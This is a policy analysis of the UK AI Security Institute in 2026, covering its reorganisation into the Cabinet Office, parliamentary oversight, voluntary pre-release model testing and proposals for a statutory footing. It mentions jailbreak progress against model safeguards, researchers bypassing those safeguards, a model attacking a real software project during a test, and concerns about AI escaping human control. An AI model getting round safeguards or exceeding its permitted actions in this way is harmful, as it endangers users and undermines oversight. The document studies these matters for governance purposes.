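AISI would never have tested many of these systems. Software that scores prisoners usually does one task, whereas AISI was set up to test the most advanced general-purpose models. A bias team at the institute would not have protected those prisoners. It would have been useful for checking the general models on which companies and public bodies build other services, such as the assistant that Anthropic was helping to develop for GOV.UK. A bias in such a model can reappear in every service that uses it.

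The government can reply that existing regulators already cover discrimination. Equality law applies to an employer whether a manager or a computer program rejects the candidate, and data protection law limits some automated decisions. On this view, bodies that understand recruitment or the benefits system should look for bias there, where it affects people. Regulators can also impose penalties, which AISI never could.

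This is a good argument against making AISI responsible for every unfair decision by a computer, but it is less convincing about testing. The committee found that the law was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated the regulators. People often do not know that AI has affected a decision about them, so they have no reason to complain. Developers can also pass legal responsibility to the organisations that use their models, and those organisations may be unable to find or correct a fault in the models.

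A regulator investigating an employer would have to show that the employer's recruitment software was unfair, probably without the kind of access AISI had to several leading models. The committee asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, and wanted whoever is best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it. If a bias arises during training, that is usually the model's developer, and a test before release would give the developer time to correct it.

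## The move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, and within a day his government announced that it would break up DSIT. A prime minister can move functions between departments without a vote in Parliament. Civil servants call this a machinery of government change.

Angela Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, said the scale of AI's advances required "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre", Computer Weekly reported. In its fact sheet of 22 July, the UK government said the Cabinet Office would lead on AI adoption across the civil service because the work was urgent, and that "to deliver this step change" it would take over AI strategy, public-sector adoption and AISI. Ministers thus justified moving AISI partly by the need to spread the use of AI, and did not mention any conflict between that work and AISI's job of testing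 AI.

City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* gave a less flattering explanation. Unnamed people familiar with the discussions told the newspaper that the idea had started inside the Cabinet Office. In 2024 Peter Kyle had moved the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, and Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, said civil servants at the centre had "always been a bit annoyed about that". Resentment may have played a part, but it doesn't explain the result very well, because the Cabinet Office did not get GDS back.

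### Where each function went

The table combines the government's fact sheet, City AM's account and a list by Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of GDS. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported Loosemore's list.

| Function | New home |
|---|---|
| AISI | Cabinet Office |
| AI strategy, with the new Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | Cabinet Office |
| AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office |
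| AI adoption by businesses, and emerging technologies | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) |
| Sovereign AI | DBIST |
| Science policy and research funding | DBIST |
| GDS, including the government's incubator for AI tools | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Online safety, disinformation and telecoms | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

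Ministers were slow to confirm the details. Chi Onwurah, whose committee had scrutinised DSIT, wrote to the three secretaries of state in early August. The press had published a list of which teams were going where, but no minister had confirmed it, and she said this worried "the thousands of civil servants affected" (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). She asked for a reply by 21 August. The ministers' letter on the changes is dated 8 September in the committee's list of correspondence.

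Some of the new boundaries are awkward. The Cabinet Office is responsible for getting civil servants to use AI, but the incubator that builds AI tools for them belongs to the culture department. DBIST is responsible for businesses' use of AI, although the taskforce in the Cabinet Office sets the overall strategy. Ball thought AI policy had ended up more fragmented than any other part of DSIT's work.

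### Whether the move separated testing from promotion

The move did separate AISI from some of the parts of government that promote AI. Sovereign AI, which had arranged DSIT's agreement with Anthropic, now answers to Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, who has no authority over AISI. GDS and the government's website moved to the culture department, so an unfavourable finding about the model behind the GOV.UK assistant would now embarrass a different secretary of state from the one responsible for AISI.

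But AISI's new department has its own reasons to want AI to succeed. The Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet houses both the taskforce, which has a remit for growth, and No 10 North, Burnham's second headquarters in Manchester. No 10 North took over local growth policy from the Treasury, and ministers call it an "engine room" of growth. AISI is also now organisationally close to the officials who must persuade the rest of the civil service to use AI.

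The move has therefore changed the conflict of interest more than it has reduced it. DSIT wanted investment from AI companies, while the Cabinet Office is mainly their customer. Suppose AISI found that hidden instructions in a document could take over a model that civil servants were about to start using. The officials in charge of adoption would have to delay the launch or accept the risk, and they and AISI's directors would answer to the same ministers. One advantage is that the Cabinet Office would hear about the fault quickly and could refuse to buy the model. But if it had already announced the purchase, it would have a reason to ask AISI for a milder report.

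Kanishka Narayan's job also rejoins much of what the reorganisation separated. He is a minister in both the Cabinet Office and DBIST, and both departments issued his main speech on AI safety in October. He therefore speaks for the testers while serving in a department that promotes the AI industry. The same conflict existed within DSIT, and Burnham has left it in Narayan's role.

It is hard to judge how much this matters without knowing who makes day-to-day decisions about AISI. Ball doubted that Narayan would oversee much of the AI work now spread across government. Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* called the arrangement "a mess" and noted that Narayan attends Cabinet without being a full member. If he has little control over AISI, his second job is less of a problem, but someone else must have that control. The obvious candidates are Burnham and Louise Haigh, the secretary of state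 at the Cabinet Office. The government could settle the question by publishing who approves AISI's budget, its senior appointments and the release of its reports.

The best argument for the new arrangement is that a prime minister has wider interests than a technology secretary. DSIT's secretary of state had a growth plan to deliver, and the public would judge it largely by how much AI companies invested. Burnham must also answer for any harm a dangerous model does to hospitals, the benefits system or national security, so he has more reason to take a warning seriously. He also has more power to act on a warning or to suppress it. The move improved AISI's chances of being heard but did little to make it more independent.

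### The reactions

Most people who objected to the abolition of DSIT feared delay, and very few were worried about AISI's independence. Matt Clifford, who had written the AI Opportunities Action Plan, called the idea "a big mistake" before the government had confirmed it, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). He said a reorganisation would waste senior officials' time at a critical moment for the economy and national security. The heads of techUK and Startup Coalition, which represent technology companies, made a similar complaint in a joint letter and named AISI among the projects that would lose momentum.

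AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed with them in public. He wrote on X that such reorganisations "basically distract departments for a year" and counted AISI among DSIT's achievements. This is useful evidence of the chair's freedom, because he was criticising the plan of a prime minister who was just taking office. But he argued as AI's promoters would, saying that a government with growth as its top priority would not reorganise in this way. He was defending the department that combined testing with promotion, and he did not suggest that AISI would be better off outside it.

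The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, supported Burnham's plan to strengthen the centre of government but opposed breaking up DSIT. In *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, its executive director, Thomas, welcomed the stronger centre, which the institute had recommended in 2024, and worried only that the changes did not go far enough. His colleague Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the break-up "a mistake". She argued that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy, and that it had only just recovered from the disruption of being created. Such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. The two views are compatible because a prime minister can strengthen his own office without dismantling a department.

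Dunlop also doubted that moving AI to the centre would speed up adoption, because GDS had struggled to change other departments when it belonged to the Cabinet Office. But Ball credited GDS's early successes to the Cabinet Office's power to push reluctant departments, and Onwurah's committee had concluded that the Cabinet Office should have housed the government's digital centre. Trendall (2026) reported in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* that the committee blamed delays in digital reform partly on the previous reorganisation, in 2024. That finding supports Hogarth's estimate of how long the disruption lasts.

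Onwurah saw merit in spreading technology policy across government, but warned that the three departments might lack the capacity to give it enough attention. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball in July that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

DSIT also had critics. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress among its faults, and thought the department too beholden to American technology companies and the hype about AI. His last complaint is the most relevant to the problem of one department both testing and promoting AI. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, expected grand plans for digital reform to recede while Reynolds looked for foreign investment, and thought that after six breathless years this "might not be unwelcome".

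### Which committee scrutinises the institute

The House of Commons usually has one select committee for each department. When a prime minister reorganises the departments, MPs amend the list of committees in Standing Order No. 152, one of the Commons' own rules, according to the Hansard Society's guide. In September 2026 they turned the Business and Trade Committee into the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, to match DBIST. Onwurah's committee became the Science and Technology Committee. Its formal remit shrank to the Government Office for Science, a small office that supports the government's chief scientific adviser, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026).

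Neither remit includes the Cabinet Office, where AISI now sits. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee has traditionally examined that department, but it focuses mainly on the civil service and the constitution. The committee that had followed AISI most closely therefore lost its formal claim to scrutinise it, though Onwurah had received assurances that its work would continue. On 15 September it questioned six outside experts about the end of DSIT, and its agenda listed the new AI taskforce as a likely subject.

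The business committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, has taken up most of the work. It asked in July to meet AISI but received no confirmation until September, and it complained about this in a letter of 7 September to Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The reorganisation or the cybersecurity test that went wrong that summer may explain the delay, but MPs had good reason to ask questions during the almost two months they waited for a date.

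AISI gave evidence to Byrne's committee on 13 October, alongside senior officials. Earlier in the session, MPs heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, and then put the former employees' evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The next day the committee opened a long-term inquiry (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee plans to return to unanswered questions and to check ministers' and companies' accounts against independent evidence.

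Byrne has a plausible claim to the subject because Narayan is a DBIST minister and DBIST is responsible for AI in business. Narayan's double role makes it harder to separate testing from promotion, but it also helps MPs to question him. If Burnham gave Narayan's DBIST role to someone else, the committee could still invite AISI, but it would have a weaker case for demanding papers about a body in another department. MPs could avoid this by naming AISI in one committee's remit.

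### Ministers' conduct since the move

Narayan was responsible for AI before and after the move, which makes the two arrangements easier to compare. In July, as a DSIT minister, he told MPs that the government could not stop the release of a frontier model. Byrne asked about AI regulation after Narayan's September statement on the summer's incidents. Narayan (2026) wrote in his reply of 23 September that safety was the government's "overriding priority" and that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not commit the government to any of them.

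Narayan went further on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, where he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. He said that laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the government appointed four inspectors in 1833, and concluded that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. AISI has the opposite problem, since it has experts but no law for them to enforce.

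The measures announced the same day were mostly plans to investigate. The Cabinet Office, AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department set them out jointly in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The most definite was an extension of two pilots in which officials had used frontier models to look for weaknesses in government computer systems. The pilots had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

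Ministers would also explore how to deal with AI systems that escape human oversight by changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They would consider how organisations could identify and report serious incidents and near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how the government should respond to an incident involving AI agents, because such an incident might spread faster than the emergencies the government normally plans for. AISI was also evaluating the newest models, after work with developers and the American government.

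In the same announcement, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was stronger language than he had used at DSIT, but his powers had not changed since July, and a developer could ignore him. According to Byrne, senior officials admitted at the hearing the next day that the government had not decided how or when it would act.

After the move, the Cabinet Office still used the language of growth. It presented the measures as a way to "drive good growth and reindustrialisation" and said that the cyber pilots would support longer-term adoption of AI in the public sector. The pilots have security value, but they also mean that AISI put its name to an announcement promoting the use of frontier models in government, very probably including models from companies that it tests.

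### The letter of 29 November

AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November. The next day he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the select committee chairs, and read out two passages from their letter. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement). In the second, they said they believed, though with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" and that this could cause serious harm.

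The government published the letter that afternoon, and AISI posted it on its website as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, under the names of de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell. Burnham had asked for the letter to be published, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Burnham then set out four principles as the start of an international conversation:

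- People must keep control of AI at every level, which means being able to tell when a system is going wrong and to intervene.
- Developers must be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and must report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly by working inside the companies.
- AI should be a force for good, with developers keeping powerful models in the hands of people who will use them well.

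Developers would have to do a lot to follow these principles, but the principles have no legal force. The third would make AISI's kind of work a normal part of developing a model. Burnham offered AISI's help to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation. By "independent" he meant independent of the developer. The principles don't cover independence from a government that buys and promotes AI, and other countries may want to know whether AISI has that independence before they rely on its results.

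He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. In September he had cut the number of Cabinet committees from twelve to seven and abolished the one for digital and technology, which left none specifically responsible for the subject. The new committee's purpose is to "unlock the opportunities" of AI while managing it safely, so ministers will again discuss promotion and risk together. Considering both together is reasonable for a committee that has to make trade-offs, but much less reasonable for an institute that has to provide the facts.

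The letter is the best evidence so far that AISI can give unwelcome news from inside the Cabinet Office. Two civil servants told the prime minister that the technology central to his adoption plans might advance beyond human control, and he published their warning within a day. The chain of command was longer under DSIT, although a prime minister could still ask to hear from AISI directly.

But the warning was also convenient for Burnham. He told the committee that he had taken considerable advice before speaking, and he had talked to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. His officials had a press release, a set of principles and a new committee ready for the day after the letter arrived. He was going to make a speech about losing control of AI, and the letter gave it scientific authority. The letter did not criticise any company by name or require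 any department to stop using a product. AISI had published equally general warnings when it belonged to DSIT, including the one in May about cyberattacks.

### What four months can show

Ministers talked about the dangers of AI more often and more urgently after the move, but the move is only one possible cause. The most obvious alternative is the change of prime minister. Keir Starmer's plan for growth had depended heavily on AI, while Burnham had other priorities, including the cost of living, social care and giving more power to the regions. Burnham might have spoken about AI in the same way if AISI had stayed in DSIT.

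The summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI would have put pressure on any government. By the autumn, people who had left AI companies were warning Parliament about them. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, was then hit by a cyberattack. Burnham's office said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, though investigations were continuing. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

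Burnham also had a diplomatic reason to talk about safety, because Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. At the United Nations in September he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up global standards for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours earlier Donald Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Burnham's speech was a clear change from February 2025, when Kyle had presented AISI's work in terms that would please Washington. Burnham now wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the group's meeting in Miami. Having a famous testing institute that issues grave warnings helps a host who hopes to lead those negotiations.

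The companies' position had changed too. Burnham said that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him governments needed to intervene because even they were worried about the pace. A minister who warns about AI when its developers are also warning about it puts much less investment at risk than one who warns alone. The events of the autumn therefore don't show how the Cabinet Office would treat a finding that a major company disputed.

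Four months of evidence cannot show that the move made AISI more independent or ministers more cautious, because many other causes could have had the same effects. The evidence does rule out the worst fears about the move, since AISI continued to test models and its directors could warn the prime minister and see the warning published. A company still withheld a model in September, but there is no reason to think that DSIT would have prevented this. Hogarth estimates that a reorganisation distracts departments for a year, which suggests that some of the disruption has yet to appear.

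A harder test will come when AISI finds a serious fault in a model that the Cabinet Office has already chosen for the civil service. Outsiders could then see how much time passed between the finding and its publication, and whether officials paused the rollout. Another test will come when Britain's G20 presidency ends, because ministers will lose an international audience for AISI's warnings and will have to decide whether to keep publishing them.

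## Testing that depends on the consent of companies

AISI can find a fault in an unreleased model only if the developer hands the model over, which no British law requires. The institute relies on the goodwill of the leading companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it. Anthropic showed the limits of that goodwill in 2026. It released one model in June after AISI had made progress towards defeating the model's safeguards, and another in September that AISI had not tested.

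### What a company can refuse

Before each evaluation, AISI and the company have to agree on which version of the model the testers will get, when they will get it and how long they can test it. The companies' memoranda of understanding with DSIT do not bind them on any of these points.

A company can withhold a model from AISI, hand it over too late for the testers to finish their work, or supply only the version with safeguards. It can also decide that a weakness the tests found is tolerable and launch the model. AISI cannot impose a deadline or a penalty in any of these cases.

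If a company refuses, AISI can wait for the launch and test the model as an ordinary customer. But developers now release some of their most dangerous models only to selected organisations, so AISI may be unable to buy access. When it can, it gets the version with safeguards, which criminals can get on the same day.

Ministers can still criticise the company, stop buying its products or tell the public that nobody in the British government has tested the model. The last would be easiest, but their stated policy is not to comment. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such access because of commercial and security sensitivities. This policy protects companies' launch plans, but it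 also lets a company refuse access without the public finding out.

Ministers applied the policy less strictly when the news was favourable. Hansard records that in May one told Parliament that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models. In September a government spokesperson named an OpenAI model that AISI had just tested.

### Fable 5 in June

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that passed dangerous requests to a less capable model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to defend important computer systems.

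AISI received both models before the launch but had little time to test them. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes a search for a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets someone use a model as though it had no safeguards. Outside testers invited by Anthropic had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one without success, but AISI "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window".

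Anthropic argued that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them take so much time and effort that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely. This is reasonable, because a company that waited for perfect safeguards would never release anything. But Anthropic also wanted to launch as soon as it safely could, and it alone decided how much AISI's unfinished result mattered. A few more weeks of testing might have shown whether AISI could complete the technique.

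Three days later, on 12 June, the American government used a power that AISI lacks and imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), American officials made this decision after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. AISI's work did not prompt the decision. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that they could identify the same flaws. It still trained an additional safeguard, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

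Peers discussed the models in the House of Lords on 16 June, while the models were still unavailable. One peer gave a stronger account of AISI's findings than Anthropic had, saying that the institute had identified ways round the safeguards before the launch, including weaknesses that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and asked for a law allowing AISI to delay or prevent a launch.

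The minister did not dispute this account. She replied that AISI had tested the models early and that the government had then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on how to protect themselves. She also said that each sector's regulators were best placed to deal with AI's risks. This did not answer the peer's point, because most of those regulators can act only after a model's release.

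Another peer asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was fixing the weakness. The minister praised AISI's "great relationships" with developers and said AISI published its findings, but did not say whether anyone had checked. The government had no power to require a fix, but it could at least have said whether it had asked for one.

If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, American officials had used their power badly, cutting off users around the world over a minor fault. But they had also made themselves hard for the company to ignore. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give designated parts of the American government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests. It made no matching promise to AISI in that announcement.

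### Mythos 5.1 in September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given the model to AISI before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute in this way, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

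AISI had tested Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the series, in April. That model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI therefore had a test and an earlier result to compare against, but it did not have the new model to test.

The Cabinet Office did not criticise the company. A spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before. But officials privately feared that American companies were becoming protectionist and that Washington alone would end up reviewing the most advanced models, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

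On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

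Neither company explained its position to the reporters. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. The company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to others in the United States and abroad as quickly as possible.

The White House's policy is therefore the most likely reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, but the evidence is incomplete. Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the launch, and AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. Both cases fit this policy if American officials had finished reviewing Astra early enough to leave AISI time to test it. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for caution, since Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during an AISI test in July.

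On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called this a big win for Britain. The next day the Cabinet Office said that AISI was evaluating the newest models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption probably lasted longer. The reported reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. By then, AISI had lost the chance to find faults in the model before customers began using it.

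The reversal also gave AISI no right of access to any model. American developers could again share their models without defying the White House, but they could still decline to.

### Place, power and jurisdiction

AISI's place in a government department, its lack of legal power and the location of the developers could each have caused these failures. The table shows how each outcome might have changed if only one of these conditions had been different.

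| What happened | If AISI had been independent of ministers | If a British law had required testing | If the developer had been British |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI had only a brief period to test Fable 5 | Little difference | The law could have set a minimum period | Little difference |
| Anthropic launched Fable 5 despite AISI's unfinished result | Little difference | The law could have delayed its release in Britain | Little difference |
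| The United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No difference | No difference | Much less likely |
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | Little difference | Probably little difference | Much less likely |
| The public learned of the refusal from a newspaper | AISI could have announced it | The law could have required disclosure | Little difference |

The failures in June came mainly from AISI's lack of legal power. It had the model and the skill to test it, but it could not demand more time or make Anthropic wait. Moving the institute out of DSIT would not have changed that. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the September episode that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth". His criticism applies more to the launch of Fable 5 than to the September episode that prompted it.

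A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but in September Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Ministers therefore had no British sale to block, although the model could still have harmed Britain, for instance if someone stole it or used it to attack British computers. A law requiring access to the model regardless of where it was sold would have meant that Anthropic, an American company, had to defy its own government to comply.

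Anthropic also had more to fear from the US government than from the British one. In June it learned that American officials could take its products off the market. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer in that position may want to work with AISI but be unable to do so safely.

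The European Union had a similar problem. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1. This supports the view that the refusal had little to do with AISI's place in the British government.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected such refusals to continue because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The reversal in October suggests he was too confident, but American officials could change their minds again, and Britain has no law that would bind them.

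The government's control of AISI did limit what the public knew. Ministers had chosen not to comment on access, and AISI's staff worked under that policy. An independent institute could have published a list of the models it had requested and the companies that had refused. A minister could still order AISI to publish that list, so even this failure was not an inevitable result of AISI's place in a department.

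### Whether ministers had less room to protest

Ministers had commercial reasons to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic, because they wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and Anthropic was already helping to build a public service. Their public response was mild in both episodes. In June, the minister in the Lords did not criticise Anthropic for launching Fable 5. In September, the Cabinet Office mentioned Anthropic only as a partner. It responded to wider warnings about AI that month by calling AISI the "best-funded, best-resourced" institute of its kind, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

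The simpler explanation for this is that AISI needed Anthropic's next model, and criticising the company might have made it harder to get. One would also expect this from a government that put investment first, but an independent institute would have had the same worry about access. In September the obstacle was also an allied government, and officials often settle such disputes in private. Burnham had met Donald Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico's report.

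Access may have returned because British ministers' protests persuaded the White House, or because the White House changed course for its own reasons. On 9 October, two days before the reported reversal, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the administration was already becoming more interested in safety.

Narayan's warning to developers on 12 October is some evidence that the wish for investment did not keep him from speaking out. But he addressed the whole industry, and he did so the day after the news that access had returned. It would be riskier for a minister to criticise one company while it is withholding a model.

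Close relations with Anthropic did not guarantee access. The company withheld Mythos 5.1 despite its memorandum with DSIT and its recruitment of Matt Clifford, who had resigned as chair of ARIA by early September, according to a letter from Byrne to the business secretary.

Officials' emails from September would be better evidence. If officials had drafted a stronger statement and a minister had removed it to protect an investment, the conflict of interest would have done real harm. If officials had kept quiet to avoid losing access to the next model, the cause would have been AISI's dependence on the company. On the public evidence, the second explanation is more likely, although both motives may have played a part.

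### The case for voluntary access

Companies voluntarily gave AISI early access to their models, which no law then required them to do. AISI was one of a few organisations that had access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release.

Cooperation can also be fast. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, and AISI's tests found a large advance in its ability to attack computer systems. About a week later, on 15 April, ministers used that finding in the *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) to warn that AI was beginning to do work that had previously required rare criminal expertise. A legal process with formal demands and appeals could easily have taken longer.

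Companies may also be more candid with a tester that cannot punish them. A law cannot easily require engineers to have helpful conversations with AISI, and a company that feared a fine might let its lawyers answer instead. In March Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had fixed many of the vulnerabilities AISI found before releasing their models. Anthropic also published AISI's progress against Fable 5's safeguards in its launch announcement.

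These benefits are large compared with no access. They are a weaker argument against any legal duty, because a law could set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more. Under a voluntary system the company also makes the final decision, even when it has a strong commercial reason to disagree with the testers.

Voluntary testing can put a cooperative company at a disadvantage too. A developer that gives AISI an extra month for testing may fall a month behind a competitor that doesn't give it any time. Anthropic wrote in June that rules on testing and safeguards should become "strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers.

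## Proposals to give the institute a basis in law

People who want AISI to have a "statutory footing" may mean protection from ministers or power over companies, and Parliament can provide either without the other. An Act could protect AISI by, for example, stopping ministers from removing its director or rewriting its remit. An Act could also give AISI, or some other body, powers such as a right to test a company's model before its release.

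The AI Security Institute (AISI) has neither legal independence from its department nor the power to refuse a licence, but other UK public bodies have one without the other. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, has had legal protection from the Treasury since 2011 but regulates nobody. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can refuse to license a drug, but it is part of the health department and uses powers that legally belong to ministers.

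Politicians also use the phrase "statutory footing" for changes that would not affect AISI. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, a peer wanted to put a set of AI principles on a statutory footing, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such principles might guide regulators, but AISI would still answer to ministers and have to ask companies for access to their models.

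### The available legal forms

AISI could stay a directorate, or ministers could make it an executive agency. An agency is still legally part of a department, but it has a chief executive, publishes its own accounts and works under a written agreement about which decisions the minister keeps. Ministers can create or close an agency without an Act of Parliament.

An Act could instead make AISI a statutory arm's-length body with its own legal identity. Ministers would probably still fund it and appoint its chair, but only Parliament could change its duties. ARIA, the research funding agency, is set up this way. Ministers can direct it on national security grounds, but they do not choose its projects.

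A regulator usually has similar protection, along with powers to demand information, impose fines or stop a sale. Parliament could turn AISI into a regulator or set up a separate one alongside it.

| | Directorate (AISI now) | Executive agency | Statutory arm's-length body | Separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders | Officials fill the director's post; ministers choose the chair | Officials, with ministers' approval | Usually ministers; an Act can require a committee of MPs to agree | Usually ministers, under rules in an Act |
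| Who funds it | The department, from its own budget | The department, with separate accounts | Usually a department, through a grant | A department, or companies through compulsory fees |
| Who sets its agenda | Ministers | Ministers, through a published plan | Its board, within duties set by Parliament | Its board, within duties set by Parliament |
| Who may publish | Officials, under ministers' control | The chief executive, though ministers can overrule | The body itself, if the Act gives it that right | The regulator, within limits on confidential information |
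| Who can compel companies | Nobody | Nobody, unless an Act gives ministers powers that the agency can use | Nobody, unless the Act provides for it | The regulator |

If Parliament created a separate regulator for AI companies and did nothing else, AISI would remain a directorate, and ministers would have the same control over it as before.

Funding is the weak point of most of these forms, because the department could still cut AISI's grant the next year even if it couldn't edit its reports. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) called for AISI to be more open about its funding and spending. It also said there was a strong case for exploring contributions from industry. A compulsory fee set by Parliament could make AISI less dependent on ministers, but voluntary contributions would make it more dependent on the companies it tests.

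### The Cabinet Office's tests

The Cabinet Office, which must approve new arm's-length bodies, applies three tests:

- The work is technical and needs outside expertise.
- Whoever does the work must be politically impartial, and the public must be able to see that.
- Someone independent of ministers needs to do the work in order to establish facts or figures with integrity.

A proposal has to pass only one of the tests. But under the guidance, a new body is a last resort, so a department must also show that it has considered other ways of doing the job.

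AISI passes the test of expertise, but this is a weak reason for change, since it recruited more than 100 technical staff as a directorate. Whether it passes the test of impartiality is less clear, because the choice of which dangers to study sometimes involves party politics, even though testing whether a model can help a novice recover a virus does not. Kyle defended dropping bias from AISI's work by saying that its staff were not politicians. An independent AISI would have had to make that choice itself or follow one made by Parliament.

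The test about facts fits AISI best. In AISI's founding paper, the UK government argued for "publicly accountable evaluations" partly because developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality. Ministers who buy AI models and want to attract the companies that make them also have an interest in the results of evaluations. The OBR exists because chancellors had a similar interest in optimistic forecasts.

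An official defending the current arrangement could reply that AISI already establishes facts from inside government. This is a reasonable argument against rushing legislation, but it does little to justify waiting until someone proves interference, because interference would be hard to detect.

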